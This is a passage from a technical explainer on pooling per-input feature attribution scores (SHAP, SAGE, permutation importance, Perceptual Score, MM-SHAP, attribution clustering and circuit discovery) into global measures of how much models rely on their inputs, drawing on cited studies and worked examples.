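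Further down, the rankings differ. In the income model, capital loss ranks eighth by mean absolute value but second by range, because a few people have unusually high losses. A developer who checks only the top few features by mean absolute value would miss this, although the extreme values could be errors in the data. Capital gain ranks third by mean absolute value (0.73) but is among the top three features for only 20% of people, while hours worked per week has a mean absolute value of 0.43 and is among the top three for 34%. In the health model, red and white blood cell counts both have a large range, but only the white cell count also ranks high by percentile range. Okeson and colleagues take this to mean that the white cell count matters for more people, while a few outliers may explain the red cell count's range.

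They also interviewed developers about how they use such rankings. The first round, in the summer of 2020, involved ten people from fields such as medicine, finance and retail. The questions were about interpretability tools in general, yet all ten said they used rankings by mean absolute value somewhere in their work. Some already knew that these rankings can underrate features that are rare but influential when present.

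Seven of the ten participants came back for a second interview of about an hour. Three saw the health model and four saw the income model. Each person first saw the usual ranking, then saw it alongside rankings by range, percentile range and frequency in the top three. Each time, they had to describe what the model had learned, explain it for a non-specialist and say how they would debug the model.

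Five of the seven people looked for features that changed position between the rankings and tried to work out why. One of them concluded that outliers had pushed capital gain up the usual ranking. Another noticed a group of patients with an implausible diastolic blood pressure below 20, which probably reflects missing or mistyped values. Three people looked for features that ranked high on every list, and felt more confident about those.

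The extra rankings also made the developers less sure that they understood the model, as Okeson and colleagues had hoped. One developer was no longer sure which ranking to trust. The most common concern was the time it would take to compare several rankings in everyday work.

The study had only seven participants, all experienced users of these tools. They all saw the usual ranking first, so some of their added caution might have come just from taking a second look. The study also didn't test whether the developers' final conclusions about the models were correct, so their lower confidence doesn't show that they understood the models better. The changes in rank are firmer evidence, though they come from only two models.

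### Words and other features that are often absent

In the robot example, every channel is present in every input. When people pool scores for individual words, most words are missing from most documents, and the result depends heavily on how the statistic treats the documents where a word doesn't occur. Here is an invented example:

| Word | Occurrences | Average absolute score per occurrence | Sum of absolute scores |
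|---|---|---|---|
| "the" | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10 |
| "awful" | 10 | 0.5 | 5 |
| a misspelt name | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The sum ranks "the" first, and the average per occurrence ranks the misspelt name first. Neither ranks "awful" first, though it is probably the word a reader most wants to know about. *Accelerating the Global Aggregation of Local Explanations* (Mor, Belinkov and Kimelfeld, 2023) describes both problems. Individual scores are noisy, and the noise can add up to a large total for a very common word. Averaging moves words up the ranking if they matter in only one or two documents. Taking the mean absolute value over all documents doesn't solve the problem with sums, because dividing every sum by the same number leaves the order unchanged.

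LIME, an attribution method that fits a simple linear model to the outputs for altered copies of one input, came with a pooling rule of its own: the square root of the summed absolute scores. The square root doesn't change the order either, so this rule also favours common words. van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, compared it with two alternatives. If W_ij is the score of word j in document i, and n_j is the number of documents where that score is not zero, the three rules are

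$$I_j^{\text{LIME}} = \sqrt{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}, \qquad I_j^{\text{avg}} = \frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{n_j}, \qquad I_j^{\text{hom}} = \left(1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}\right) I_j^{\text{LIME}}$$

The last, homogeneity-weighted rule uses the entropy H_j, which measures how evenly a word's importance is spread over the model's classes. H_min and H_max are the lowest and highest entropy of any word. A word whose importance falls entirely within one class keeps its full LIME value, while the word with the most even spread gets zero. This lowers the scores of words like "the", which appear in documents of every class.

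Van der Linden and colleagues tested the rules on two classifiers, one that labels sentences as positive or negative and one that sorts newsgroup posts into 20 topics. They removed words from each document in order of pooled rank and measured how far the probability of the predicted class fell. LIME's own rule did only slightly better than removing words at random, and the first words it removed mattered no more than random ones. Both alternatives did clearly better. The average did slightly better than the homogeneity-weighted rule on the sentences, but the homogeneity-weighted rule led by a larger margin on the newsgroup posts. A likely reason is that a word can be important for one topic and irrelevant to the other 19, and its appearances in those other topics lower its average.

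Mor and colleagues found almost the opposite. They used Anchor, a method that marks a word as an anchor if the prediction usually stays the same when the other words change at random. In their tests on tweets and product reviews, the plain average did worst, while LIME's rule, applied to counts of anchors, did about as well as the best alternative. The disagreement may come from how each paper tested its rankings. Van der Linden and colleagues removed the highest-ranked words that each document contained, so every document lost some. Mor and colleagues removed only words from a single list of 20 for each class, so documents with none of those words didn't change. A list of rare words can't do well on this test because it affects so few documents, and the average picked out rare words, such as "narrower", "tipping" and "mouths" for toy reviews.

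One simple fix is to ignore words with fewer than five occurrences. Mor and colleagues also propose a statistical model in which some anchors are real and the rest are noise. With the setting they used, which assumes that half of the anchors are noise, a word's score before a final smoothing step is

$$2 \times (\text{its share of all anchors}) - (\text{its share of all non-anchors})$$

Suppose "the" makes up 5% of the anchors and 8% of the other words, while "broke" makes up 3% of the anchors and 0.1% of the other words. Then "the" scores 2% and "broke" scores 5.9%. On the real toy reviews, the rule's top ten words for genuine reviews included "disappointment", "broke" and "waste", though they also included "not", "but" and "it". The rule did hardly better than LIME's on the removal test, and Mor and colleagues argue for it mainly by pointing to its more informative word lists.

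They also checked that the listed words affect the model. Adding a sentence with the word "disappointed" to spam reviews of toys reduced the classifier's accuracy by 32%, while using "unsatisfied" instead reduced it by only 2%. This is good evidence that the model responds to that particular word and not just to its meaning.

Rare features cause similar trouble outside text. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied reward models, which score a chatbot's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. They trained a small network to predict how well a reward model judges a pair of answers, based on features such as differences in length or politeness, and pooled the network's SHAP scores. They found the mean absolute value inappropriate for features that are rarely active, and added the harmonic mean rank:

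$$\text{HMR}_j = \left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{1}{\text{rank}_{ij}}\right)^{-1}$$

Here rank_ij is feature j's rank by absolute score on input i, and the average covers only inputs where the feature is active. A feature that ranks first on half of those inputs and fourth on the other half gets 1.6, compared with an ordinary average of 2.5, so the measure favors features that are sometimes dominant. In the robot example, the battery would get 1, the best possible score, because it ranks first on the only input where it is active.

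The new statistic made little difference for groups of features. On one of the two datasets, both statistics ranked all twelve groups in the same order when predicting how well the reward model judges pairs from its training data. One group covered rare cases, such as answers that aren't in English or that break a safety policy. Verhoeven and colleagues say that these cases have large effects when they occur, but the group ranked last on both statistics. Its harmonic mean rank was 11.32 out of 12, which suggests that the group figures also included pairs where none of the group's features were active.

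The hospital would face the same problem with a laboratory test that doctors order for one patient in fifty. It is probably more helpful to report separately how often the test is present and its mean absolute score when it is. Scores for patients without the test are also worth examining separately, because the model may treat a missing result as informative.

### Averaging before or after dropping the signs

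One can also average the signed scores first and then take the absolute value. The result never exceeds the mean absolute value, and the two are equal only if a channel's scores never have opposite signs. For the robot's camera, the absolute value of the mean is 0 and the mean absolute value is 1.6, while for the microphone both are 1.

Serramazza, Le Nguyen and Ifrim (2026), in *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction*, use both versions to choose channels in recordings from many sensors, so that slow classifiers can train on less data. They train a fast classifier, score a sample of recordings against a fixed reference, and average each channel's signed scores over time. Opposite effects within one recording can therefore cancel before either version applies. They then pool over recordings in two ways:

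$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{ij}\right| \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} |A_{ij}|$$

where A_ij is the averaged score of channel j in recording i. Averaging first plays down channels with mixed signs, while taking absolute values first finds the most active channels. Serramazza and colleagues cut each ranking at the point where the scores level off, and keep only the channels that make both lists.

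This is a strict rule. If the robot's engineers kept the top two channels from each ranking, averaging first would select the battery and the microphone, and taking absolute values first would select the camera and the battery. Only the battery is on both lists, so they would drop the camera, even though it has the largest effect on four of the five inputs. The rule may suit someone who wants a small set of channels with consistent effects, but it would be a poor measure of reliance.

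On artificial data with 20 informative and 20 useless channels, the best version of the rule kept 19 informative channels and no useless ones. On four real datasets, the most accurate version discarded 82% of the channels on average, and classifiers trained on the rest reached a mean accuracy of 69.2%, compared with 66.5% for classifiers trained on all channels. An older method based on distances between classes did about as well, at 69.7%, but discarded only 65% of the channels.

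Serramazza and colleagues report results only for channels on both lists, so it's unclear whether either ranking alone would have done as well. They did find that changing the reference from the average of the classes' typical recordings to zeros, with everything else the same, reduced the number of informative channels kept from 19 to four.

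## How does reliance differ from usefulness for accuracy?

SHAP scores depend only on the model's outputs, so a pooled score can be large whether a channel moves the outputs towards the truth or away from it. Telling these cases apart requires the correct answers, which for the hospital means knowing which patients got worse. Two common measures, permutation importance and SAGE, use the correct answers to calculate how much a feature lowers the model's error.

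### Permutation importance

To measure the permutation importance of heart rate, the hospital's staff would first record the model's average error on labelled data. They would then give each patient the heart rate of another patient at random, leave everything else alone and run the model again. The importance of heart rate is the rise in error. In symbols, if ℓ is the loss (the penalty for a wrong prediction), Y the correct answer and X′ⱼ a value of feature j from a random other case,

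$$\text{PI}_j = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(X'_j, X_{-j}),\, Y\bigr)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f(X),\, Y\bigr)\bigr]$$

where X₋ⱼ stands for all the other features. *Distribution-Based Feature Attribution for Explaining the Predictions of Any Classifier* (2025) traces the method to Leo Breiman in 2001, and a version for any type of model to Fisher, Rudin and Dominici in 2019. Each shuffle gives a slightly different result, so people usually average several. *Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025), for example, shuffles each feature 30 times on data that the model was not trained on, and reports SHAP scores alongside because they measure something else.

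Permutation importance takes little compute and is easy to explain. But it creates the same unrealistic combinations of feature values as interventional SHAP, and it only removes one feature from an otherwise complete input.

### SAGE

SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, considers every subset of features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, define the value of a subset S as the amount by which it lowers the model's expected loss:

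$$v_f(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f_\varnothing, Y\bigr)\bigr] - \mathbb{E}\bigl[\ell\bigl(f_S(X_S), Y\bigr)\bigr], \qquad f_S(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\bigr]$$

Here f_∅ is the model's average prediction, which uses no features, and f_S is its average prediction when only the features in S are known. A feature's SAGE score is its Shapley value in this game. The scores add up to the total reduction in loss from using all the features. A feature that makes the predictions worse can get a negative score.

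A SAGE score is also the average, over all labelled inputs, of the SHAP scores one would get by explaining the loss instead of the output. Computing those one input at a time is slow, because each input needs many subsets before its own scores settle down. Covert and colleagues avoid this by spreading the work over the whole dataset:

1. Pick a random labelled input and a random order of the features.
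2. Start from the average prediction and record its loss.
3. Reveal the features one at a time in that order. At each step, fill in the features that are still hidden with values from other cases, average the resulting predictions and record the new loss.
4. Credit each drop in loss to the feature just revealed.
5. Repeat with a new input and a new order, and average the credits.

Suppose the model f = 2x₁ + x₂ has independent features that average zero, and the loss is squared error. For the input (1, 1), the correct answer is 2. With neither feature revealed, the prediction is the average, 0, and the loss is 4. Revealing x₂ first changes the prediction to 1 and lowers the loss to 1, so x₂ gets credit for the drop of 3. Revealing x₁ next changes the prediction to 3 but leaves the loss at 1, so x₁ gets 0. In the other order, x₁ gets 4 and x₂ gets −1. A single pass uses only one order, so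 it explains this input poorly, but the errors average out over thousands of passes.

The procedure stops when the largest standard error is below a chosen fraction, such as 1%, of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. In Covert and colleagues' tests, averaging SHAP scores of the loss took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs to reach the same values.

The definition of f_S is observational, but in practice step 3 fills in the hidden values as interventional SHAP does, so a feature the model ignores gets a score of zero.

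### A linear example

The difference between reliance and usefulness is easiest to see in a linear model. In this example, the inputs are independent standard normal variables and the loss is squared error. An input X with true weight b contributes bX to the target, while the model has learned the weight w, so it adds wX to its prediction.

The SHAP score of X is wX, and the mean absolute value of a standard normal variable is √(2/π), so the mean absolute SHAP score is about 0.80 × |w|. This formula doesn't include the true weight b.

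For SAGE, compare the error with and without X. If the model doesn't know X, it uses the average, which is 0, and misses all of bX. The expected squared error from this is b². If it knows X, the remaining error is (b − w)X, with an expected square of (b − w)². The other inputs and any noise add the same amount in both cases, so the reduction is

$$b^2 - (b-w)^2 = 2bw - w^2$$

For permutation importance, the model instead uses the value X′ from another case. The expected squared error from bX − wX′ is b² + w². Subtracting (b − w)², the corresponding error with the original X, gives an importance of 2bw.

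| True weight b | Model weight w | Mean absolute SHAP | SAGE | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 4 | 8 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.60 | 0 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.80 | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the input is unrelated to the target, but the model relies on it (0.80), which makes its predictions worse (−1). Permutation importance does not detect this harm because it replaces one irrelevant number with another, which leaves the error as large as before. SAGE instead averages the predictions before it computes the loss, which removes the noise.

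In the second row, the input is informative, but the model gives it twice the right weight, and the excess cancels the whole benefit. The SHAP column alone can't distinguish this row from the first, where the weight is right. In the last row, the model ignores an input that would be very useful to a better model, and all three measures are zero.

SAGE can also measure reliance if the model's own outputs replace the correct answers. Then b equals w, and the score is w². Covert and colleagues show that for squared error, this version and ordinary SAGE agree when the model predicts the true average of Y for every input. In the linear example, the difference between them is 2w(w − b), so for an input the model uses, reliance and usefulness differ exactly when the learned weight is wrong.

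### How well SAGE works in practice

Covert and colleagues compared SAGE with simpler measures on five datasets. They drew thousands of random subsets of features, trained a new model on each subset, and checked whether the features' total importance predicted the new model's loss. These are the correlations for SAGE, permutation importance and *feature ablation*, which trains a new model without one feature and records how much worse it does:

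| Dataset | SAGE | Permutation importance | Feature ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 0.994 | 0.992 | 0.978 |
| Bike rentals | 0.982 | 0.980 | 0.965 |
| Credit quality | 0.957 | 0.957 | 0.262 |
| Breast cancer subtypes | 0.861 | 0.858 | −0.037 |
| Handwritten digits | 0.487 | 0.486 | −0.454 |

Ablation fails on the datasets with many overlapping features, because a retrained model can replace almost any single pixel or gene with others. SAGE's lead over permutation importance is tiny, and on this evidence alone would hardly justify the extra computation. SAGE did better in another test on the digits, where new models trained on only the pixels it ranked highest were the most accurate. Permutation importance had given negative scores to many pixels in the centre of the image, where the digits are.

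In the most practical experiment, Covert and colleagues corrupted test data by changing how one feature was recorded. The model uses 16 features, such as the month and the length of the call in minutes, to predict whether a bank's marketing call will succeed. The loss is cross-entropy, and always predicting the overall success rate gives a loss of 0.361.

| Test data | Loss | Improvement on 0.361 |
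|---|---|---|
| Recorded correctly | 0.204 | 0.157 |
| Month increased by one | 0.300 | 0.061 |
| Call length in hours | 0.507 | −0.146 |
| Call length in seconds | 0.870 | −0.509 |

With call length in the wrong unit, the model did worse than a constant guess. The loss alone shows that something is wrong, but not which feature is responsible. SAGE scores divide roughly the improvement in the last column among the features, and comparing them with the scores on correct data pointed to the faulty feature. For example, when the months were off by one, the score for month fell far below its usual value.

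Detecting the month error is more impressive, since a simple range check would catch calls that seem to last 60 times too long. Pooled SHAP could easily miss the month error, because if May is recorded as June, the model may respond just as strongly to the wrong month as it would to the right one. But the test covered only three errors on one dataset, each in a single feature, and the method needs correct answers for the new data, which often arrive late.

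### The dispute over vision-language models

The same distinction explains a disagreement about models that answer questions about photographs. *Perceptual Score* (Gat, Schwartz and Schwing, 2021) measures how much a model relies on an input channel, such as the photograph, by swapping in that channel's content from another random example and recording how much accuracy drops. This is permutation importance with a whole channel as the feature and accuracy in place of the loss.

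LXMERT, a model that takes an image and a text, had an accuracy of 69.0% on VQAv2, a large set of visual questions. Its accuracy fell to 36.5% with random images and to 27.4% with random questions. The Perceptual Score is the size of the drop, so it is 32.5 points for the image and 41.6 for the question. These scores can't be read as shares of the model's accuracy, because an answer that needs both the image and the question counts in full for each. Together they come to 74.1 points, more than the model's whole accuracy.

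Gat and colleagues recommend two ways of rescaling the score. To make tasks easier to compare, they divide it by the gap between perfect accuracy and the accuracy of always giving the most common answer. Dividing by the model's own accuracy instead makes models easier to compare, and can change their ranking. LMH, a weaker model than LXMERT, lost only 26.4 points with random images, but that was 48.6% of its accuracy, slightly more than LXMERT's 47.2%.

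Accuracy-based scores are good at exposing shortcuts. On another version of the question set, where typical answers differ between training and test questions, a training method called CSS had raised accuracy well above LMH's. Yet on yes/no questions, random images lowered CSS's accuracy only from 83.1% to 82.5%. Gat and colleagues suspected that the altered examples CSS adds to its training data had mainly changed the balance of "yes" and "no" answers. When they trained LMH with that balance but with unaltered images and questions, its accuracy rose from 52.2% to 57.5%, close to CSS's 57.9%.

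Hu, Li and Zhou (2022), in *SHAPE*, keep accuracy as the payoff but divide it with Shapley values. If V is the accuracy with the listed channels present, a model with two channels gives channel 1 the score

$$S_1 = \frac{V(1,2) - V(2) + V(1) - V(\varnothing)}{2\,V(1,2)}$$

Zeros replace an absent channel, and V(∅) is the accuracy of always guessing the most common class. A separate cooperation score, based on V(1,2) − V(1) − V(2) + V(∅), measures what the channels achieve only in combination.

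One of their tasks is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, with each sentence as a channel. A model that combined the sentences at every layer was 84.9% accurate and had a cooperation score of 51.0. A model that combined them only at the end was 69.8% accurate and had a cooperation score of 10.6. As percentages of accuracy, the more accurate model's SHAPE scores for the two sentences were 25.5% and 35.3%, while its Perceptual Scores were 47.7% and 61.0%. These figures contradict Hu and colleagues' claim that the two approaches measure the same contribution when there are only two channels. SHAPE splits joint gains between the channels, whereas the Perceptual Score credits each channel with all of them.

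Both scores also depend on how easy the task is to guess. On a task that uses speech and its transcript to detect sentiment, always answering "positive" is right 71% of the time. The text therefore gets a SHAPE score of only about 11%, even in models that are right 80% of the time and gain almost nothing from the audio. On tweets with three possible sentiments, one model lost 65.0% of its accuracy when the text was swapped at random. Hu and colleagues found that it lost 97.3% when the new text came from a tweet with a different sentiment, and nothing when the sentiment was the same. The 65% loss therefore reflects near-total dependence on the text, because about a third of the random replacements happen to lead to the right answer.

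Parcalabescu and Frank object to all measures of reliance based on accuracy. Suppose a model answers "truck" for a photograph of a bus. Its answer would probably also be wrong for a random image, so the accuracy doesn't change and the image scores zero, even though the model did use it, but badly. Correct answers can cause the same problem. A model that correctly rejects the caption "a cat" for a photograph of a dog will most likely also reject it for a random photograph. The image again scores zero, although the model may have compared it with the caption.

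This objection seems right if the aim is to measure reliance. In an invented example, swapping the photographs changes 60 of a model's 100 answers: 35 from right to wrong, 5 from wrong to right and 20 from one wrong answer to another. Accuracy falls by only 30 points. Counting all 60 changes would meet the objection about wrong answers without Shapley values or labels, but it would still miss changes in confidence that don't alter the answer.

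Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, MM-SHAP, is based on absolute Shapley values and gives LXMERT a text share of 51.5% on visual questions. They call this balanced and reject the finding that the model prefers text. They side with an earlier study by Stella Frank and colleagues that found a preference for images, and cite a text share of 41.9% in support. But that figure comes from a test of whether captions match images, so it doesn't show which input LXMERT relies on when it answers questions. On GQA, a second set of visual questions, MM-SHAP gives a text share of 57.8%.

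The results are also closer than they look. Text accounts for 41.6 of the combined Perceptual Score of 74.1, or 56%, which is less than five percentage points above MM-SHAP's figure.

The Perceptual Score shows that LXMERT's accuracy on this dataset falls more with a wrong question than with a wrong image. This is partly because the question itself can narrow the answer, as when "how many" calls for a number. The gap also depends on the mix of questions. On yes/no questions, accuracy falls almost equally, by 20.7 points with a wrong image and 21.5 with a wrong question. On questions that need neither a number nor a yes or no, it falls by 44.1 and 57.4 points. MM-SHAP shows that words and image patches change LXMERT's output by similar amounts, given MM-SHAP's reference input and way of dividing the image, but it doesn't show whether those changes improve the answers.

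### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Suitable measure | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| How far does the channel move the output? | Mean absolute SHAP score | no |
| How often would different content change the answer? | Swap the channel's content and count the changes | no |
| How much accuracy is lost if the channel's content gets mixed up? | Permutation importance or Perceptual Score | yes |
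| How much does the channel lower this model's error, and does it do harm? | SAGE | yes |
| Would a new model do as well without the channel? | Train one without it | yes |

A measure of reliance and a measure of usefulness are often worth computing together. If the nurses' notes had a high mean absolute SHAP score and a SAGE score near zero, the hospital would know that the notes change many risk scores without making them more accurate overall, and would have a good reason to examine how the model uses them.

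Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, doubt that Shapley values match what people want to know. In one example, f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x has a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, the output is 2. The average output is 0, so x scores +2. A person might conclude that a higher x would raise the output further, but 2 is already the maximum. Kumar and colleagues also show that if a model multiplies independent features that average zero, all the features get the same score, whatever their values. At x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 0.1, for instance, the product is 1 and each feature scores 0.5. Yet adding 0.1 to x₂ doubles the output, while adding 0.1 to x₁ raises it by only 1%.

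Kumar and colleagues say data scientists might want to know whether a feature was processed incorrectly, whether the model uses spurious correlations, whether it has inappropriate biases, and whether adding or removing a feature would improve accuracy. They argue that Shapley-based methods may help investigate these questions but don't directly answer any of them. This seems correct for pooled SHAP. SAGE does better on processing errors, as the bank data show, but it needs labels and a set of normal scores for comparison. Measuring the effect of removing a feature requires retraining, because a new model may get the same information from other features. Spurious correlations and bias need separate tests, such as checking the model on data where the correlation no longer holds, or comparing its errors between groups of patients.

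They also cite evidence that people misread the scores. In a study by Kaur and colleagues, many data scientists misunderstood what SHAP shows but still used it to decide whether a model was ready to deploy. Weerts and colleagues tested whether SHAP explanations helped people judge if individual predictions were correct, and found no evidence that they did. SHAP scores are computed without the correct answer, so there is little reason to expect them to show whether a prediction is wrong.

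## When does one average hide several different uses?

Two models can have the same profile but use their inputs very differently. In a hypothetical example, two models each read a text and an image. Model A uses only the text in half of cases and only the image in the other half, while Model B uses both equally every time.

| Model | Text share, first half | Text share, second half | Mean text share |
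|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The difference matters if the camera fails. Model A then loses all the information it was using on half of its inputs and none on the rest, while model B loses some on every input.

With two channels, a histogram of the text shares is enough to tell the models apart, because A's histogram has peaks at 0% and 100% and B's has one peak at 50%. With dozens of channels, splitting the log into groups of inputs and pooling the scores within each group is more practical.

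### Groups known in advance

The simplest way to split the scores is by a field already in the log, such as task type, output class or user group. The hospital could pool its scores by ward. If the nurses' notes had a 70% share in psychiatry and a 10% share in surgery, and the wards were equally large, the overall share would be 40%, which is far from the share in either ward.

Splitting the average by group only helps if the model relies on different inputs in different groups. Suppose model A uses a note's text only when it is longer than 50 words. If every ward writes as many short notes as long ones, every ward gets a text share of 50%, and you can't see the switch by comparing wards.

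Scores pooled within a group can also depend on inputs outside it. In *VARSHAP*, Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) simulated two datasets, each with three groups of patients, A, B and C. In the first, all three groups followed Y = X₁ + 0.2X₂. In the second, A and B followed the same equation, but C followed Y = X₁ − 0.05X₁X₂. For a patient at the centre of group A, the model behaved the same way in both datasets, yet the SHAP score of X₂ went from positive to negative. SHAP filled in absent features with values from all three groups, so the change in group C affected the scores in group A.

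Drawing the reference values from group A alone would prevent this, but it would also change what the scores measure. The night-shift patients in the earlier example had a mean score of 3 for a when the reference was the whole log, which reflects how they differ from patients overall. If the reference were the night shift, that mean would be zero, and the scores would measure only how these patients differ from one another.

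### Global Attribution Mapping

When the right groups are unknown, a clustering algorithm can look for similar rows in the attribution matrix. *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) argues for clustering the attribution scores instead of the inputs because clusters of scores show the different ways inputs reach similar predictions.

Global Attribution Mapping, which Ibrahim, Louie and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Global Explanations of Neural Networks*, works as follows:

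1. Take the absolute value of every score and divide each row by its total, so that each row becomes a list of shares.
2. Rank the features in each row by share.
3. Calculate the distance between every pair of rows from their ranks and shares.
4. Pick K rows at random as *medoids*, the representatives of K clusters.
5. Assign every row to its nearest medoid, then make the most central row of each cluster its new medoid. Repeat until the clusters settle.

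The result is K typical profiles, each with the number of inputs it represents. To choose K, Ibrahim and colleagues suggest starting with the silhouette score, which compares how close each row is to its own cluster with how close it is to other clusters.

They offer two distances for step 3. If feature i has rank σ(i) and share σ_w(i) in one row, and rank π(i) and share π_w(i) in the other, its weight is the product of its shares, w_i = σ_w(i)π_w(i). The distances, adapted from Kendall's and Spearman's rank correlations, are

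$$d_K = \sum_{i<j} w_i w_j\,\mathbb{1}\bigl[i \text{ and } j \text{ swap order}\bigr], \qquad d_S = \sum_i w_i\,\bigl(\pi(i)-\sigma(i)\bigr)^2$$

Suppose text, image and audio have shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 in one row and 0.3, 0.6 and 0.1 in the other. Only text and image swap order, and each has a weight of 0.18. So d_K is 0.18 × 0.18, or about 0.03, and d_S is 0.18 + 0.18 = 0.36. The Spearman version, d_S, is faster to compute when there are many features.

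For models like A, multiplying the shares can make the two most different uses possible count as identical. If one row is all text and the other all image, both weights are zero, and so are both distances. Real scores are rarely exactly zero, but the distance still shrinks as the rows become more specialised. Adding up the absolute differences between the shares would avoid this.

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the method on data with two planted groups. In one group only feature A separated the two classes, and in the other only feature B did. They trained a small neural network to about 99% accuracy and computed LIME attributions for 2,000 test inputs. The silhouette score was highest for two clusters, matching the number of planted groups.

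| Planted split | Cluster sizes | Share of A in first medoid | Share of B in second medoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 50% | 953 and 1,047 | 93% | 95% |
| 75% / 25% | 1,436 and 564 | 94% | 87% |

The sizes are close to the planted ones. The product weights did no harm here, probably because rows with the same order have a distance of exactly zero, so even a small distance between the groups was enough to separate them. The test was also easy, because the features ranged from 0 to 2 in one group and from 3 to 5 in the other, so the raw values would have separated the groups too.

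On real data about poisonous and edible mushrooms, the clusters were less distinct. With one attribution method, spore-print colour ranked first for 54% of the mushrooms and odour for the rest, but on average eight of the top ten features were the same in all three clusters. The differences may be useful, but they look more like variations on one strategy than three separate strategies.

### Spectral relevance analysis

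Clustering can also reveal a use that nobody had thought of as a channel. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn*, introduced spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, for image classifiers. The name Clever Hans comes from a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated cues. The method has four main steps:

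1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the images of one class.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Link similar heatmaps in a graph and compute the eigenvalues of a matrix that describes the graph.
4. Look for a large gap between successive eigenvalues. If the heatmaps formed four completely separate groups, for example, the four smallest eigenvalues would be zero and the fifth would not.

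A person then looks at the images in each cluster, often on a two-dimensional map that places similar heatmaps close together.

Lapuschkin and colleagues applied this to a Fisher vector model, an older type of image classifier, trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. They found four clusters for pictures of horses. In one, the classifier responded to the horse and rider, and in another to hurdles and other riding equipment. In the other two, it responded to a source tag, a line of text naming where the photograph came from. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this kind of tag.

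They then edited the photographs to test whether the classifier relied on the tag. Cutting out the tag gave the classifier much lower confidence in "horse", and adding the tag to a picture of a Ferrari changed its prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are stronger evidence than the clusters because they test reliance directly.

The heatmaps that highlight the tag formed two clusters because SpRAy compares heatmaps position by position, and the tag appears in different places in portrait and landscape photographs. So the number of clusters isn't necessarily the number of strategies. Pooling by channel would have missed the tag, since the tag and the horse are both part of the image.

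SpRAy also showed that a neural network trained on the same photographs recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each picture square. Lapuschkin and colleagues had inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this.

*Software for dataset-wide XAI* (Anders, Neumann and colleagues, 2026) repeated the horse analysis with newer tools. The heatmaps for birds formed one fairly uniform group, but those for horses included small outlying clusters, one of them made up of pictures with a copyright notice. The paper recommends looking closely at such small clusters.

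### Clusters in language models

Researchers have recently found similar mixtures in language models, although they mostly score connections inside the model rather than input channels. A *circuit* is a set of internal components and connections that carries out a task. To find one, researchers usually average each connection's attribution score over many examples and keep the highest-scoring connections.

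Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, tested what happens when the examples come from two tasks, addition and remembering which object is in which box. They measured how well each circuit reproduced the behaviour of the full model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than a baseline with the circuit disabled.

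| Examples used to find the circuit | Match on addition | Match on boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Boxes only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Half of each | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well as the specialised ones on both tasks, so one could not tell from its results that it combined two mechanisms. An average can therefore score well on a test of accuracy and still be wrong about how the model handles individual inputs.

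An average can also hide different uses within one task. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of task variants, such as the same sentence in the active and the passive voice. Each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant in only 43 of the pairs. They propose clustering the examples by their scores before averaging, and treat the clusters as hypotheses to test.

The right groups may also differ between models. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traced a circuit for each prompt in a task where the model has to pick the correct one of two names. The circuits formed clear clusters, which depended on the order of the names in GPT-2 and on smaller differences in wording in Pythia. Sorting the prompts by name order would have revealed the split in GPT-2 but could have missed the one in Pythia.

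### Importance within regions

Clusters of logged inputs don't directly show how to classify a new input. In *Regional Explanations* (2026), Amoukou and Brunel (2026) divide the input space itself into regions and give each region its own importance scores. Their method, R-LOCO, builds on feature ablation, which they call LOCO ("leave out covariates"), and has four steps:

1. Train one model on all the features, and one more for each feature with that feature left out.
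2. For every logged input, record how much worse the prediction gets without each feature. This gives one row of numbers per input.
3. Cluster these rows and average them within each cluster.
4. Assign a new input to the cluster whose members it most resembles, and use that cluster's averages as its scores.

The paper's simplest test is a model that outputs x₁ + x₂ if x₆ is zero or negative, and x₃ + x₄ if x₆ is positive. All the inputs are independent and range from −1 to 1. SHAP has trouble with this model because, when x₆ is absent, it fills in values from other examples, and half of these switch the model to the other sum. For a negative x₆, the Shapley formula gives x₁ a score of ¾x₁ and x₃ a score of ¼x₃. If x₁ is 0.2 and x₃ is 0.8, the scores are 0.15 and 0.20, so x₃ ranks higher even though changing it alone would not affect the output.

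Amoukou and Brunel checked how many of the features that really mattered for each input were among a method's highest-ranked ones, leaving out the switch itself. The other two tests use more complicated models with switches:

| Method | Simple switch | With curved terms | With interactions |
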